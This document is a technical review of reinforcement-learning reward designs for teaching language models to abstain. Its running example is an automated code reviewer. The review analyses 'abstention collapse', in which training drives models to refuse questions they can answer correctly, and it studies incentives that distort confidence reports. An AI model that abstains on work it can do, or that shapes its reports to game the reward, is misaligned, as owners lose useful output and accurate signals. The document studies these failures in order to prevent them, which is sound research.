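Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of judging correctly on four changes in five, which are doubtful, and a 98% chance on the fifth, which is clear. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong verdict, judging a clear change earns 0.8 points on average and judging a doubtful one loses 3. The reviewer should judge the clear changes and escalate the rest, which earns an average of 0.16 points per change. Judging everything loses 2.24 per change, and escalating everything earns 0.

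Che and colleagues model the readout as v = weight × signal + bias, where the signal lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how promising the item looks. The bias is the same for every change. If the reviewer starts with the same v for every change, training moves the bias in proportion to σ′(v) × (0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 0.8). The doubtful changes contribute −2.4 to the sum and the clear ones +0.16, so the bias falls and the reviewer gives fewer verdicts on both kinds of change.

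The reviewer could keep giving verdicts on clear changes by learning a larger weight on the signal. But the weight's gradient also contains σ′(v), so this learning slows as the reviewer stops giving verdicts. Che and colleagues prove that the weight grows no faster than the logarithm of training time during the collapse. An unbounded signal would make it easier to escape the collapse, because a clear enough change could outweigh any negative bias.

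A separate parameter for each change would avoid the collapse. Each v would then settle at v₀ + m/β, which is 82 for the clear changes and −298 for the doubtful ones, so the reviewer would follow Chow's rule on both. With these numbers, the anchor would cause errors only very close to the threshold, where the reviewer would wrongly give verdicts on changes with a chance between 0.898 and 0.9. But separate parameters would not help with changes outside the training set, so a useful reviewer has to share parameters across changes.

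### Why the reward curve looks healthy

The average reward rises during the collapse. In the example, a reviewer that judges every change loses 2.24 points per change on average, and each verdict it stops giving brings that average closer to zero.

The rate of this rise follows from the same factor. Let a be the share of changes that still get a verdict. Once a is small, σ′(v) is roughly equal to a, so v falls at a rate of about 2.24a. The share a falls at a times that rate, or 2.24a². The average loss is L = 2.24a, so L shrinks at a rate of L². The solution is

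1/L = 1/L₀ + t,

where L₀ is the loss at the start of this phase and t is training time in units that absorb the learning rate. After a while, L is close to 1/t whatever the loss per verdict.

| Training time t | Average reward | Share of changes with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about −0.1 | 4.5% |
| 100 | about −0.01 | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | about −0.001 | 0.045% |

The average reward rises quickly and then levels off, as it does in successful training, so a designer who watches only that curve can miss the failure. The coverage curve shows it at once. This calculation ignores the anchor and the slow growth of the weight. Che and colleagues' full result puts L between multiples of 1/(t log² t) and 1/t, under further conditions that a designer can check from training logs.

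In theory, the collapse is temporary. As the weight grows, the few remaining answers shift towards items that are worth answering, and the average reward eventually becomes positive. In Che and colleagues' main simulation, this happened at a training time of about 11,500. Reducing β from 0.001 to 0.0001 changed that time by only 3%, so the anchor had almost no effect on it.

A deployed model that always takes its more likely action recovers even later, because its probability of answering must first exceed 50% on some items. In the same simulation, that took until about 33,000. With a weaker or stronger signal, the model had still not recovered at 10 million, so recovery time is hard to predict.

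### How group normalization changes the penalty

GRPO adds a second problem because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When answers are rare, this division removes the penalty the owner chose.

Suppose the code reviewer writes eight reviews of one change. In seven, it escalates the change and receives a reward of 0. The table shows what happens to the one review that gives a verdict.

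| The single verdict | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of the verdict | Advantage of each escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (+1) | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, penalty 1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, penalty 9 | −1.125 | 2.98 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 moves a wrong answer's reward nine times as far from the group average, but it also makes the standard deviation nine times as large, so dividing one by the other cancels the change. If only one of G outputs answers and the rest abstain, the advantage is always √(G − 1) for a right answer and −√(G − 1) for a wrong one. Training therefore penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, so the effective penalty is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, whatever penalty the owner set.

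The penalty still matters in groups with more than one verdict. Suppose the reviewer gives one right verdict and one wrong verdict, and escalates the other six times. With a penalty of 9, the right verdict gets an advantage of +0.66 and the wrong one gets −2.63. With a penalty of 1, they get +2 and −2. But such groups become rare as the reviewer abstains more. If it gives a verdict 1% of the time, about 96% of the groups of eight that contain any verdict contain exactly one.

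When the chance of being right is between 0.5 and the intended threshold, the two effects oppose each other. Training makes answers rarer when they are common, because the penalty counts then, and more common when they are rare, because it does not. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate settles at a level of the order of 1/G, where G is the group size. For a change with a 60% chance of a right verdict, a penalty of 9 and groups of eight, the reviewer would end up giving a verdict about 17% of the time, if the change has its own parameter and there is no anchor. Under Chow's rule, it should never give a verdict on this change.

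If a reviewer with two possible verdicts always gives the more likely one, its chance of being right is at least 50% on every change. Group normalization would then tend to stop it from abstaining on everything, but would lead it to give too many doubtful verdicts instead. Where the reviewer is confidently mistaken and its chance of being right is below 50%, training still pushes it towards abstaining.

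Methods that subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation keep the owner's penalty, but they do not prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every reward is equal and sampling new ones, as a method called DAPO does, does not prevent it either. When the model answers one time in 1,000, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions and provide no training signal. Discarding these groups increases the effect of each training step, but each step then requires more samples. Che and colleagues prove that the reward's expected effect per sampled output stays the same.

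The researchers checked the claim about the penalty by training only a four-parameter gate, using real questions and answers that a program had already graded. Once answers were rare, training's push on the gate did not depend on the penalty. When they raised the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which the normalization's effect changed fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

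### Collapse in language models

In their main experiments, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. To meet the first condition, they chose questions so that the model's measured accuracy was between 15% and 35% on four-fifths of them and at least 90% on the rest. The penalty was 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.818.

The model had to begin its response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", and a refusal ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering each question without sampling. They included a KL anchor and used a training method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalization could not cause a collapse.

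On 500 high-accuracy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer correctly when the researchers forced it to respond, averaging 94–97% accuracy throughout training. They sampled 256 forced answers per question and calculated a lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy for each question. In the three runs, this bound stayed above the threshold at every check for 461, 433 and 432 of the 500 questions, so abstaining on those questions was not honest.

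Three control runs tested whether the low-accuracy questions caused the collapse. They used the same questions, anchor and random numbers but removed the reward's effect on the low-accuracy questions. The median probability of answering the high-accuracy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three. The low-accuracy questions therefore caused the model to abstain on the high-accuracy ones, through parameters that both groups share.

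At the end of training, the reward gradient in the collapsed models was zero, and the anchor's gradient on the decision to answer was below 0.000000001. In the control, the reward gradient was 108 at the same step. These measurements are direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, because without them the anchor's failure could have been explained by the anchor being too weak.

Training can collapse even when the starting model is not overconfident, as happened in a single run with Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the model answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer when given the option to refuse, compared with 91% without that option. Within ten training steps it had collapsed, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The control's median rose from 0.555 to 0.93 in the first ten steps.

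The larger model then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, when its median probability of answering the high-accuracy questions returned to 1.0. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on many of them. The recovery fits the theory, but an owner could easily have stopped training thousands of steps earlier and concluded that the model could not answer any questions correctly.

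These experiments are convincing evidence of the mechanism but weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because all the models belong to one family, the questions have short answers, and the researchers built the mixture to meet the first condition. Grading errors do not explain the results. A manual check found that the program had marked some correct answers wrong, but the corrected average accuracy was about 46%, still far below the threshold of 81.8%.

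A larger difference from reviewing is that the model must choose at the first token whether to answer. A code reviewer usually reads and reasons before it escalates, and by then it has much more evidence than the question alone provides. Che and colleagues did not test abstentions that the model writes in its own words. Their proofs also do not cover ordinary language models, in which the decision to answer and the content of the answer share parameters, so the evidence for those models comes from the experiments.

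### Why a confidence report avoids the collapse

The confidence report removes the third condition, because the model has to answer every question during training. Suppose it reports confidence c when its true chance of being right is p. Under the Brier score, the push on c is 2(p − c), which does not shrink as c approaches zero. If p is 0.95 and c has fallen to 0.01, the push back up is 1.88. The push on v from the same question, for a gate that answers 1% of the time at a penalty of 4.5, is only about 0.007.

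Che and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with equal numbers of easy items (a 90% chance of being right) and hard items (20%), and a penalty of 4.5. The table shows coverage after training for models with a weak, medium or strong signal of which items are easy.

| Signal | Best possible coverage | Abstention as an action | Confidence report with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
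| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

Part of the difference between the two columns of results comes from their different anchors. The confidence model's anchor penalized changes in its parameters, because its report follows directly from the input and so has no action probabilities for a KL anchor to compare. When the researchers gave the other model the same kind of anchor, its coverage rose to 23.4% with a medium signal and 46.8% with a strong one, but stayed at zero with a weak one.

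They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to report its confidence on the same mixture of questions, using a reward that combined correctness with the Brier score. Coverage rose from 47% to 78–81% across three runs, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single 7B run ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

A small linear probe, not the model itself, produced these confidence reports from the model's internal state after the model had read the question and before it answered. At the start, the probe's confidence exceeded the threshold on only 47% of a group of questions that the 1.5B model got right more than 90% of the time, so the quality of the probe limited coverage more than the model's knowledge did.

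A written confidence, as in Damani and colleagues' RLCR, may be more vulnerable. If the model chooses its confidence as a token, training again has less effect on that choice as one option becomes almost certain. Che and colleagues expect this to do little harm because language models usually start out overconfident and so rarely report confidence near zero at first.

Training can also stall where the score is flat. Che and colleagues tested a Brier score that was flat below a threshold, so all reports below it received the same score. The rule was still proper, but it no longer pushed low reports up or down. With a threshold of 0.750 and a moderate anchor, the learned confidence stuck at 0.7499. A scoring rule with an added abstain option also has a flat region, so it may cause the same problem.

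### Does the first condition predict collapse?

Mohamadi and colleagues tested several penalties on three tasks, so their runs provide an independent check. The first condition is that answering everything must lose score, so it should hold wherever a model collapsed.

In the medical experiment, the model got 48.0% of questions right after a warm-up that taught the format and before any penalty. The thresholds for the four penalties run from 50% to 91%, so the model started below all of them, although at a penalty of 1 the gap is too small to matter much. It started clearly below the threshold at penalties of 2, 5 and 10, but abstained on nearly every question only at 10. At a penalty of 5, it still answered 7% of questions, accurately enough to earn a positive score.

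The paper does not give a starting accuracy for the puzzles, but the length limit restricts how high it could have been. Before training, 25% of responses to easy puzzles and 90% of responses to hard ones ran over the limit. Easy puzzles made up two-thirds of the set, so the model finished only about 53% of its responses. Each over-long response lost 1.5 times the penalty, so even if every finished response had been right, the average score at a penalty of 1 would have been 0.53 − 0.47 × 1.5 = −0.17. The condition therefore held at the start for every penalty above zero, but only the model with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

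Accuracy later in training is a better guide to which penalties led to collapse than starting accuracy, which does not separate them from the rest. The table uses each model's final accuracy when trained without a penalty as a rough measure of what it could learn. That accuracy was 84% on the puzzles, 88.5% in mathematics and 50.1% in medicine.

| Task | Penalty | Threshold | Answering everything loses score at the final accuracy? | Result |
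|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1, 2, 5 | 50–83% | No (narrowly at 5) | Selective abstention |
| Puzzles | 10 | 91% | Yes | Near-total abstention on easy puzzles, then recovery |
| Puzzles | 20 | 95% | Yes | Total abstention |
| Mathematics | 1, 2, 5 | 50–83% | No | 6–13% abstention |
| Mathematics | 10 | 91% | Yes | Unstable period, then 34% abstention |
| Medicine | 1 | 50% | Too close to call | 46% abstention |
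| Medicine | 2, 5 | 67%, 83% | Yes | 79% and 93% abstention |
| Medicine | 10 | 91% | Yes | 99.6% abstention |

On the puzzles and in mathematics, training was unstable only at penalties where answering everything would still have lost points at the end of training. At lower penalties, the models probably learned to solve enough problems, and to finish within the limit, before they stopped answering. Che and colleagues describe the same competition between learning and collapse. If accuracy rises above the threshold soon enough, the first condition no longer holds and training pushes the model towards answering instead of abstaining.

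The condition does not show which models will recover. It held on the puzzles at penalties of 10 and 20, but only one of those models started answering again. This is consistent with the theory, which treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient. In Che and colleagues' simulations, the condition held at any penalty above about 1.2, but models with penalties up to 3.5 answered almost from the start. Long collapses appeared only at penalties of about 4 or more, and whether they appeared depended on how well the model could tell easy items from hard ones.

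The medical results are harder to classify because near-total abstention may have been close to the best policy for the model with a penalty of 10. To identify a collapse, the researchers would have had to force that model to answer, as Che and colleagues did, and look for questions it got right more than 91% of the time.

In the puzzle runs, Mohamadi and colleagues had switched the anchor off and used a training method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so neither the anchor nor group normalization caused the total abstention at a penalty of 20. The reward alone can start a collapse, while a weakened anchor explains why training does not prevent one.

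The same condition helps explain why Wei and colleagues' TruthRL and Pan and colleagues' method reduced errors without total abstention. Both build on a penalty of 1, where the threshold is only 50% and group normalization leaves the penalty unchanged. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Llama model gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones on CRAG, so answering was not clearly worse than abstaining. A code reviewer with a penalty of 9 for wrong approvals starts from a less favourable position, because even approvals that are right 85% of the time lose half a point each on average.

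## Methods for keeping abstention between the extremes

Designers have proposed several methods that keep abstention as a learned action but stop training from producing a model that always or never abstains. Most of them change the reward for abstaining. A good method must keep the abstention rate away from 0% and 100% and leave the switch between answering and abstaining at the owner's threshold. The switch is the probability of being right, p, at which answering and abstaining earn the same average reward. Comparing it with the owner's threshold tests whether a method rewards honest abstention.

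### Tuning a fixed reward

The simplest remedy is to try several fixed rewards for abstaining and keep the one that gives a reasonable mix of answers and abstentions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built on a ternary reward for question answering that Godin and colleagues proposed in 2019. They gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected reward only when the probability of being correct is above (r + 1)/2. They trained two small models with GRPO on four-option medical exam questions.

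| Reward r | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.38 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen did well but Granite stopped answering. Before training, answering every question would have earned Qwen 0.35 points on average, slightly more than the 0.3 for always abstaining, while Granite would have earned −0.06.

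Granite may have lost very little by abstaining on every question. At r = 0, it was right on 71% of the questions it answered (15 of every 21), above the threshold of 0.65. Keeping those answers at r = 0.3 would have earned about 0.32 points per question instead of 0.30. The test set had only around 100 questions, too few to detect such a difference.

Tuning r has a drawback because r also reflects how the owner weighs wrong answers against abstentions. A designer who lowers r from 0.3 to −0.25 to get Granite answering again also lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 0.65 to 0.38. An owner who wants a threshold of 0.9 needs r = 0.8, well above any value in the experiment.

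### Supervised warm-up

Changing the reward has no effect on a model that never abstains. On competition mathematics, Granite used the "I don't know" option on 0.03% of problems before training and on none afterwards. Jha and colleagues therefore added a warm-up that first trained the model on example answers that included abstentions. One version replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". The other, based on R-Tuning, replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong.

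Both versions made the model abstain on mathematics, but neither made it more useful.

| Training | r | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random warm-up | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| R-Tuning warm-up | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

If each error subtracts λ points and abstaining earns nothing, the model without a warm-up scores 66 − 34λ per 100 problems and the one with the random warm-up scores 35 − 26λ. The model with the random warm-up scores higher only when λ is above 3.9, where both models score far below zero. At any λ, the owner would do better with either the model without a warm-up, which never abstains, or no model at all.

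Random labels also teach a model to abstain without teaching it which questions to abstain on. On the medical questions at r = 0, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered after the random warm-up, compared with 71% without it, although these percentages rest on fewer than 30 answers each. After the R-Tuning warm-up, it abstained on 4–8% of questions at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1, so the reward had almost no influence on how often it abstained. Jha and colleagues suggest using fewer abstention examples, perhaps 10–20% for the random version.

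### Tying the reward to the success rate

A fixed reward gives a model as much for abstaining on an easy question as on a hopeless one. Pan and colleagues argue that the reward should depend on p. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p, so they set its reward to the difference, 1 − 2p. Answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Abstaining is therefore better when

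1 − 2p > 2p − 1, which means p < 0.5.

The plain ternary reward with a penalty of 1 has the same threshold. The new reward only doubles the gap between the two choices, from 1 − 2p to 2 − 4p, strengthening the incentive on both sides of 0.5. If a reviewer always gives the more likely of two verdicts, p is at least 0.5, so 1 − 2p is never positive and the adjustment can only discourage escalation.

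An owner who wants a threshold of 0.9 has to change the rewards for both verdicts and abstentions. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong verdict, a verdict earns 10p − 9 on average, and the matching reward for abstaining is 9 − 10p. These are equal at p = 0.9, so the reviewer switches from abstaining to giving a verdict there. If the owner raises the penalty to 9 but leaves the abstention reward at 1 − 2p, the reviewer switches at 10/12, or about 0.83.

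Pan and colleagues found that putting 1 − 2p directly into GRPO's reward changed each group's average and standard deviation, which weakened the push towards correct answers on hard questions. Accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. Their method, TIAR, computes advantages from the ordinary ternary reward, then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention. It estimates p, the chance of a correct answer, as the share of correct answers among the group's attempts. With a penalty of 9 for wrong answers and a group standard deviation of 3, the unmodified adjustment would put the switch from abstaining to answering at p = 0.75.

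Llama 3.1 8B did better with TIAR than with the plain ternary reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions from AbstentionBench, a benchmark that includes many questions with no proper answer. The main measure was an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions the model abstained on. Each result comes from a single training run. Applying TIAR's adjustment at 30% strength gave worse results than applying it fully or not at all, which may reflect variation between runs. The benchmark also tests whether the model abstains when a question can't be answered, not whether it abstains when its chance of being right is below a threshold.

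### A courage factor

*To Answer or to Abstain* estimates p before abstention training begins, using a version of the search agent that always answers. Its method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a base reward of 1 − p^γ for abstaining, with p raised to at least 0.05. The exponent γ, which the researchers call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. The switch is where p = 1 − p^γ:

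| Courage factor γ | Switch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 (the researchers' preferred setting) | 0.25 |

The courage factor can lower the threshold but never raise it above 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 would need γ to be about 22.

Even that might not work for a reviewer, because a success rate measured on one item can differ from the chance of being right. Suppose a code reviewer approves ten similar changes every time it sees them, and nine are acceptable. Its measured success rate is 1 on nine changes and 0 on the other, although its chance of being right on such a change is 0.9. The reward 9 − 10p still works, because its average over the ten changes is 0, the same as at p = 0.9. With γ = 22, the reward for abstaining is 0 on nine changes and almost 1 on the tenth. In general, the average reward for abstaining is about the share of wrong verdicts, so the switch point drops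 back to 0.5.

### Correcting the abstention rate

AWA-RL also adjusts the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more or less often than expected. The expected rate for a batch is the average of 1 − p^γ. The reward falls to −1 if the model abstains on everything and rises to 1 if it never abstains.

Suppose the expected abstention rate is 40% and the model abstains on 70% of questions. The excess is 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the reward for abstaining moves halfway from its base value to −1. If the base reward is 0.9 on a question the model will almost certainly get wrong, abstaining now earns −0.05, while a wrong answer earns 0. Until its abstention rate falls, the model does better by answering every question, even when it has almost no chance of being right.

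The correction can also make the model abstain on questions it should answer. In a batch where p is 0.6 on every question and γ = 1, the switch is at 0.5, so the model should answer them all, but the expected abstention rate is still 40%. Training would tend to settle at an abstention rate of about 27%, where the reward for abstaining reaches 0.6 and abstaining earns the same as answering.

The method does stop the collapse. Training from scratch with a fixed reward had ended in near-total abstention, but with AWA-RL and γ = 0.2 it produced 24.6% abstention and 45.9% correct answers. For agents that had trained on examples first, the advantage over a fixed reward was smaller:

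| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |

With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL gave about four more correct answers per 100 questions than the fixed reward of 0.2, with roughly the same number of errors. With γ = 1, its results fell almost on the line between those of the fixed rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. At a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, always abstaining would score higher than any of these agents, because at most 75% of their answers were right.

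A strict quota would control the abstention rate even more tightly, but it wouldn't determine which items the reviewer abstains on. Suppose 700 of 1,000 code changes are clear, with a 98% chance of a correct verdict, and 300 are doubtful, with a 60% chance. At a penalty of 9, a verdict on a clear change earns 0.8 on average and one on a doubtful change earns −3. A reviewer that escalates the 300 doubtful changes scores 560 on average, while one that escalates 300 at random scores −238, though both meet a 30% quota exactly. AWA-RL is better than a strict quota because its base reward still favours abstaining on harder questions.

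Che and colleagues describe a stabilizer that needs no target rate. The usual KL anchor weakens as answers become rare, so theirs measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, which makes the penalty for never answering infinite. For a reviewer that starts by giving verdicts 88% of the time, this anchor's pull approaches 0.88β as verdicts disappear. With β = 0.01 and a loss of 3 points per verdict, the reviewer would still give a verdict about 0.3% of the time. That leaves a few verdicts to train on and barely changes the owner's losses, but the result is theoretical.

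### Agreement among samples

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, reward a model when its stated confidence matches the consistency of its answers. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure", which counts as abstaining. A second model groups answers with the same meaning. An answer marked "sure" earns a point if at least five of the ten answers agree with it, and an answer marked "unsure" earns a point if fewer do. Correct answers earn a separate reward, partly to stop the model from raising its consistency by repeating one wrong answer.

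The threshold therefore applies to agreement among the samples, not to the chance of being right. With only two possible verdicts, the more common one always appears at least five times in ten, so a code reviewer would learn to answer "sure" on every change. Raising the threshold to nine would help only if verdicts that appear nine times in ten were right 90% of the time. A reviewer that approves a faulty change in all ten samples would still earn the point for answering "sure".

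The method, called FISCORE, transferred well to a different kind of question. After training on questions about relations between facts, Llama 3 8B scored 70.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 65.0 for the best alternative, on a measure that combines answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones. On the kind of question used in training, FISCORE scored lower than R-Tuning, 74.3 compared with 79.0. The measure doesn't account for how much harm errors do, so it can't be used to decide which model is better for an owner who penalizes errors heavily.

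### Bayesian estimates of reliability

A group of eight or ten answers provides little evidence about p, especially when most are abstentions. After one wrong answer and seven abstentions, TIAR estimates p as 0 and makes its largest adjustment. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian estimate instead. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the group's right and wrong answers. Abstaining earns 0.5 × (2b − 1), where b is the resulting probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below a chosen threshold τ.

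With τ = 0.5, one wrong answer gives b = 0.75 and a reward of 0.25. Four wrong answers and no right ones give b = 0.97 and a reward of 0.47, so the reward grows with the evidence.

The formula includes the owner's threshold, τ, but the narrow range of the abstention reward limits the effect of τ. A correct answer earns about 1 and a wrong one about −1, so with an abstention reward between −0.5 and 0.5, answering becomes the better choice when the model's chance of being right reaches a point between 0.25 and 0.75. CalibraRL also subtracts half the Brier score of the model's confidence from the reward for answering, which raises the upper limit to about 0.79 for a calibrated model, even if τ is set to 0.9. Small groups are another obstacle, because even seven right answers out of seven leave a 43% probability that the model's accuracy is below 0.9.

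The table compares the average results of CalibraRL and the plain ternary reward across three sets of factual questions. The percentages are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ternary, penalty 1 | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ternary, penalty 1 | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
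| Qwen2.5 7B | CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

Qwen gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Llama avoided some errors but lost about as many correct answers. That is no gain at the penalty of 1 used in training, but it would be a gain for an owner who sets a higher penalty. Changing τ had no consistent effect. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 increased precision on one set of questions but hardly changed it on another.

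Zhang and colleagues also tried an R-Tuning warm-up, which raised Llama's share of wrong answers from 14.2% to 25.2%. The untrained model already abstained on about 36% of these questions when given a suitable prompt, so it did not need a warm-up to learn to abstain. A warm-up makes sense mainly for models that hardly ever abstain, like Granite on mathematics.

### Rewarding coverage across questions

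Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, reward coverage at a set error level. Their method, CARE, trains the model to report its confidence instead of choosing whether to abstain, so it cannot collapse into always abstaining. CARE pools answers to several questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping the error rate within a limit, such as 5%. A correct answer earns points if its confidence is above the cut-off and loses points if it is below, and a wrong answer does the opposite. The number of points depends on the distance from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 and squared distances, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.04 and a wrong one loses 0.04.

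CARE greatly increased coverage at low error rates. The table compares Qwen2.5 7B trained with CARE and with RLCR's Brier-style reward. It shows the largest share of answers that a cut-off could accept with at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong.

| Training and test questions | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on other sets | 12.3% | 23.6% |

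The researchers chose each cut-off using the same answers they tested it on, so an owner who needs a margin of safety from audits would get less coverage. Coverage also depended on the size of the pool. In mathematics at 5% error, pools of 32 answers to a single question gave no coverage, 384 answers gave 42.4%, and 2,304 gave 28.7%. A pool of 5,000 that included answers from earlier versions of the model gave none.

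The coverage reward alone does not encourage honest confidence reports. One answer hardly moves the cut-off, so we can treat it as fixed. The expected reward is then (2p − 1) times a quantity that rises with the stated confidence, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. The model therefore does best by stating 1 whenever p is above 0.5 and 0 whenever it is below, whatever error limit the owner chose. CARE's reward also includes a Brier score and two bonuses for using varied confidence values, which counter this incentive. Removing one bonus cut coverage in mathematics from 42.4% to 30.2%, and removing the other cut it to 20.1%, while removing the Brier score had little effect. Like any error limit, CARE's applies to the average of the accepted answers, not to each one.

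### Restoring a threshold of 0.9

| Method | Switch as published | Change needed for a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | (r + 1)/2 | Set r to 0.8, or the penalty to 9 with r = 0 |
| AWA-RL | 0.5 or lower, before the batch correction | Use a penalty of 9 and a base reward of 9 − 10p, and base the expected rate on the share of items below 0.9 |
| TIAR | 0.5 | Use a penalty of 9 and an adjustment based on 9 − 10p |
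| FISCORE | Half of the samples agree | Choose the agreement cut-off from audited verdicts |
| CalibraRL | At most about 0.8 | Use a penalty of 9 and larger groups |
| CARE | 0.5 for the coverage reward alone | Rely on the Brier score for honest reports, and choose the cut-off from audits |

These changes follow from the formulas, and none of the papers tests them. A higher penalty brings back the conditions for collapse, so an owner who restores the threshold may also need a stabilizer. All six methods used GRPO, whose group normalization cancels the penalty once answers are rare. The corrected rewards therefore need a training method without that normalization.

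### What to log during training

Three measurements on a fixed set of held-out items can reveal a problem before training ends.

The most direct method is to measure coverage on items the model can solve. The owner can find these items by forcing the model to answer each one repeatedly, as Che and colleagues did, and 29 correct answers out of 29 are enough for a threshold of 0.9. Repeated reviews of one code change measure only consistency, so the owner of a reviewer should group similar audited changes and measure how often the reviewer's forced verdicts are right in each group. The owner should repeat the check during training, because training can also change the model's ability.

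Coverage by difficulty shows whether the model abstains on the right items. The table lists the patterns to look for when the owner splits items at the threshold.

| Behaviour | Coverage below the threshold | Coverage above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Honest abstention | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| Never abstaining | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Collapse | Falling to 0% | Falling to 0% |
| A 30% quota filled at random | 70% | 70% |

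The third measurement is the model's score relative to always abstaining, which is the share of correct answers minus λ times the share of wrong ones, with λ set from the owner's costs. The training reward is a poor substitute under methods such as AWA-RL, which change the reward for abstaining during training, so the total can shift even when the model's behaviour doesn't. A score below zero means the owner would do better without the model. A score near zero is ambiguous. After the R-Tuning warm-up, Granite at r = 0 abstained on 96.1% of mathematics problems and got 1.9% right and 2.0% wrong, so its score at λ = 1 was almost zero. Abstaining that often could be correct for a model that can solve almost nothing, but the same model had solved about half of the problems before training.

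## Whether abstention follows the price the owner sets

A reviewer that avoids both extremes may still abstain at the same rate no matter how serious its errors would be. Suppose the code reviewer's approval threshold must rise from 0.9 to 0.98 for a release to hospitals. The easiest way to tell the reviewer is to state the new threshold in the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) recommend stating thresholds in benchmark prompts in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

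Their rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, where t is the stated threshold. At t = 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, −3 and 0, the same values as the ternary reward with a penalty of 3. The scores in this section use the rescaled values, so a model that always abstains gets 0.

### Checking coverage and reversals

An owner can run the reviewer on the same changes at several thresholds and check two things without knowing which verdicts are right. First, coverage should never rise as the threshold rises. Second, the reviewer should never escalate a change at a low threshold but judge it at a higher one. Such a reversal is inconsistent because if the reviewer's chance of being right is below a threshold of 0.75, it is also below one of 0.9.

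Counting reversals can reveal a problem that coverage does not show. Suppose the reviewer judges 60 of 100 changes at a threshold of 0.75 and 50 at 0.9. Coverage has fallen, as it should, but if the reviewer escalated ten of those 50 changes at 0.75, it cannot be comparing a fixed estimate for each change with the threshold.

A reviewer can pass both checks without abstaining honestly, either by escalating everything or by escalating more of the longest changes each time the threshold rises.

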